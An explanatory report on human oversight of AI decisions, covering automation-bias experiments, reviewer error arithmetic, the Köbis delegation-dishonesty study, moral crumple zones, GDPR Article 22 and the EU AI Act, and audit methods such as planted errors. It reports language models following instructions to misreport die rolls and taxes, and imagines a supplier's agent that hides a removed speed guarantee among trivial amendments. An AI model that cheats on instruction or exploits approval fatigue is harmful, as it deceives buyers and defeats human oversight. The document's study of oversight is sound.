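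Even with money and feedback, participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers. Because they received both together, the experiment does not show which mattered more. A purchasing manager seldom gets such quick feedback, because a packaging machine may take weeks to arrive. In a separate experiment, regular users of the chatbot solved 12% of the puzzles on which it was wrong when they had a 30-second limit, compared with 20% without a limit.

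The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. Among people using the AI, paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%. Removing the AI would have helped more, since people without it got 27% right.

These tasks are mostly artificial, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in much of the research on oversight. A plant engineer who has worked with cartons for 20 years has better reasons to doubt a wrong speed than a volunteer has to doubt a puzzle answer. But the engineer also has other work to do and may be tired.

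### When the reviewer makes a better system worse

Reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them. Suppose an AI system gets 20 of 1,000 orders wrong. If a reviewer catches 10 of those but wrongly rejects 3% of the 980 good orders, or about 29, the number of mistakes rises from 20 to about 39.

The reviewer may still save money, because approving a bad order can cost more than rejecting a good one. If a bad order wastes $1,000 and rejecting a good one causes a delay that costs $50, the reviewer prevents $10,000 of losses and causes about $1,500 in delays. But in a task where both mistakes are equally harmful, this reviewer should not intervene.

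*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Where the AI was better than the human, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by about half a standard deviation. Where the human was better, the two together did better than the human alone by almost as much. Across all the experiments, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

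Expertise does not reliably help people make good use of an AI's advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues found that experienced tutors often overrode an AI's correct judgements about how to praise students, while people with no tutoring experience followed the advice more consistently and gained more from it.

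Experts resist bad advice better than beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports encouraging results. It tested people who checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond. People with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did at least as well as the assistant alone. The task may have helped, because checking a case against one requirement at a time is more like comparing two carton sizes than deciding whether a purchase seems sensible.

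*Man and machine* (2026) cites research on judges who receive an algorithm's recommendations. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it did not have. This is another reason to ask the plant engineer about an unusual carton.

Information may not be enough if people have no reason to act on it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. One AI system favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as often as others followed a system that ignored gender and nationality. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests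 above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The 2023 experiment used simple models, but its lesson about incentives probably does not depend on the model.

### Instructions that leave out the dishonest part

People can also distance themselves from a decision on purpose. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a machine.

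| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who set the dial could get the machine to cheat without telling it to misreport anything. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who delegated were very similar.

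In later experiments with written instructions, people acting as agents followed instructions to cheat outright only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing lost them money. Four language models followed such instructions in about 60% of cases in a tax game and 95% in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instruction was the most effective remedy.

The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also only a few cents. But the finding about the dial concerns people, so better models would not necessarily change it. For example, a head of sales can tell a quotation system to "win the order" without ever having to tell it to quote 120 cartons a minute for a machine that packs 90.

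A company can make it harder to get a dishonest quotation through a vague instruction by requiring explicit rules, such as quoting only speeds from a test with the buyer's carton size. The head of sales then has to remove the rule, and leave a record of doing so, to get that quotation. It also makes sense for whoever chooses a system's goal to answer for what the system does to pursue that goal, since otherwise people could protect themselves by giving vague instructions.

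### The nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system. This can happen by accident or by design.

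The postmasters in the Horizon scandal are a clear example, because they could not inspect or correct the software but had to repay the false losses it reported. The employee with 72 seconds per order could end up in a similar position. Their name will be in the log beside every faulty order, but the log probably won't include who decided that one person should approve 300.

One reply is that whoever sets the limits and can stop the system should be responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a related idea called tracing, the ability to link the system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. For the 300 orders, that person is probably the manager who set the workload. The manager can hire a second reviewer, lower the agent's spending limit or switch it off. Financial regulators apply similar reasoning when they impose duties on senior managers.

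It is easier to hold someone responsible for a pattern of failures than for a single one, as with Matthias's lift. The manager could not have prevented the wrong carton size in one particular order, and an off-switch helps only with later orders. A buyer who wants somebody to answer for that one order may have to accept an explanation and a remedy from the manager.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 such policies and finds that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. The promise of oversight then makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review and reject the plan.

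A food manufacturer could adopt the middle part of Green's proposal, even though it does not need a public vote to buy a machine. Before relying on its approvers, it would test whether they catch mistakes.

### How the law identifies a token approval

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

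European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee sign everything, because a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the five conditions, but the guidance sets no minimum time for the review and does not require the employer to reward reviewers who rightly refuse to approve a decision.

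The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, neither company might have had to give the applicant the protections of Article 22.

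The judgment sets no percentage for what counts as drawing strongly on a score. If a bank clerk rejects 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score probably determines the decision. The bank has a much stronger case that a person decides if the clerk reads each file and rejects 60.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The act lets firms make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the person affected and allow them to respond, get human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. For many decisions, a human therefore no longer has to be involved until the person affected complains.

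Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little on whether overseers can realistically do all this for each decision.

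Under the EU AI Act, high-risk commercial decisions include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and hiring or managing workers. Software that only detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2025) warns that companies can use a "filter" in the act to exclude some systems from the high-risk class. It also calls human oversight "not a blanket solution", because overseers may rely too heavily on the AI or miss its mistakes.

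| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing someone a loan | Yes, if solely automated | Yes |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Yes, if solely automated | Usually |
| Pricing someone's car insurance | Perhaps, if the effect is significant | No |
| A company buying a packaging machine | No | No |

The duties in the last column were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they start in August 2028. Until these duties apply, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide test of whether a human really took part in a decision about a person. A company that wants real human control over its purchases must design it itself.

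### Which decisions a person should see

The employee with 300 orders could spend the same six hours differently. Suppose ten of the orders are large and hard to undo, and a fault in one of them costs $50,000, while a fault in one of the other 290 costs $100. If 1% of each group is faulty and no faults are caught, the average daily loss would be $5,000 from the ten large orders and $290 from the rest.

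| What the employee does | Share of faults caught | Average daily loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | $5,290 |
| Approves all 300, at 72 seconds each | Half | $2,645 |
| Approves only the ten large ones, at 36 minutes each | 90% of faults in large orders | $790 |

The threshold works best here because the employee spends their time on decisions where a mistake is expensive. The catch rates are invented, but the result would reverse only if the employee made very poor use of the extra half hour.

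A threshold relies on sorting the orders correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software then blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the safest ones and sends the rest to a person. If the software misfiled one large order in ten as routine, the average loss in the example would rise from $790 to $1,240.

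Sampling can protect the orders below the threshold. The employee could spend five hours on the ten large orders and the remaining hour on 20 of the others, chosen at random. At a 1% error rate, this finds only one faulty order a week. But if a software update makes 20% of routine orders faulty, the first day's sample will include four of them on average and has a 99% chance of including at least one. The manager can then stop the agent before it places thousands of bad orders.

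Sampling helps much less if nobody fixes the cause. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated a market in which a platform and its sellers exploited the weaknesses of AI shopping agents. When buyers ignored the agent and chose the best product themselves in 10% to 20% of purchases, the harm fell by only 9% to 20%. Correcting the agents' bias towards products in certain positions would address the cause.

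After-the-fact review works best for orders that the company can cancel or return. If a supplier accepts returns for 14 days, someone can check the week's orders on Friday. It is a poor fit for the packaging machine because that purchase is hard to undo.

AI companies have reached similar conclusions about approvals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for asking people to approve only high-impact or uncertain actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity have warned that users who see too many requests start approving without looking. A dishonest supplier's agent, for example, could exploit this by sending 50 trivial amendments to a contract and then one that removes the speed guarantee. Software that highlights every change to the guarantee would be a better defence than asking the employee to concentrate harder.

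Fatigue also makes a long record of approvals hard to interpret. Visa's Jack Forestell expected agents to offer to stop asking after a thousand approvals. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

A company can find out whether its reviewers actually check proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm.

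The planted errors are the most informative of these. An employee who catches half of the three faulty orders a day rejects only 0.5% of all orders, which looks like rubber-stamping. An employee who rejected orders at random could have the same rejection rate and catch almost nothing. If the company plants 100 errors over a few months and the employee finds 50, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The manager who set the workload then knows how many faulty orders to expect, and can't later claim to be surprised by them and blame the employee.
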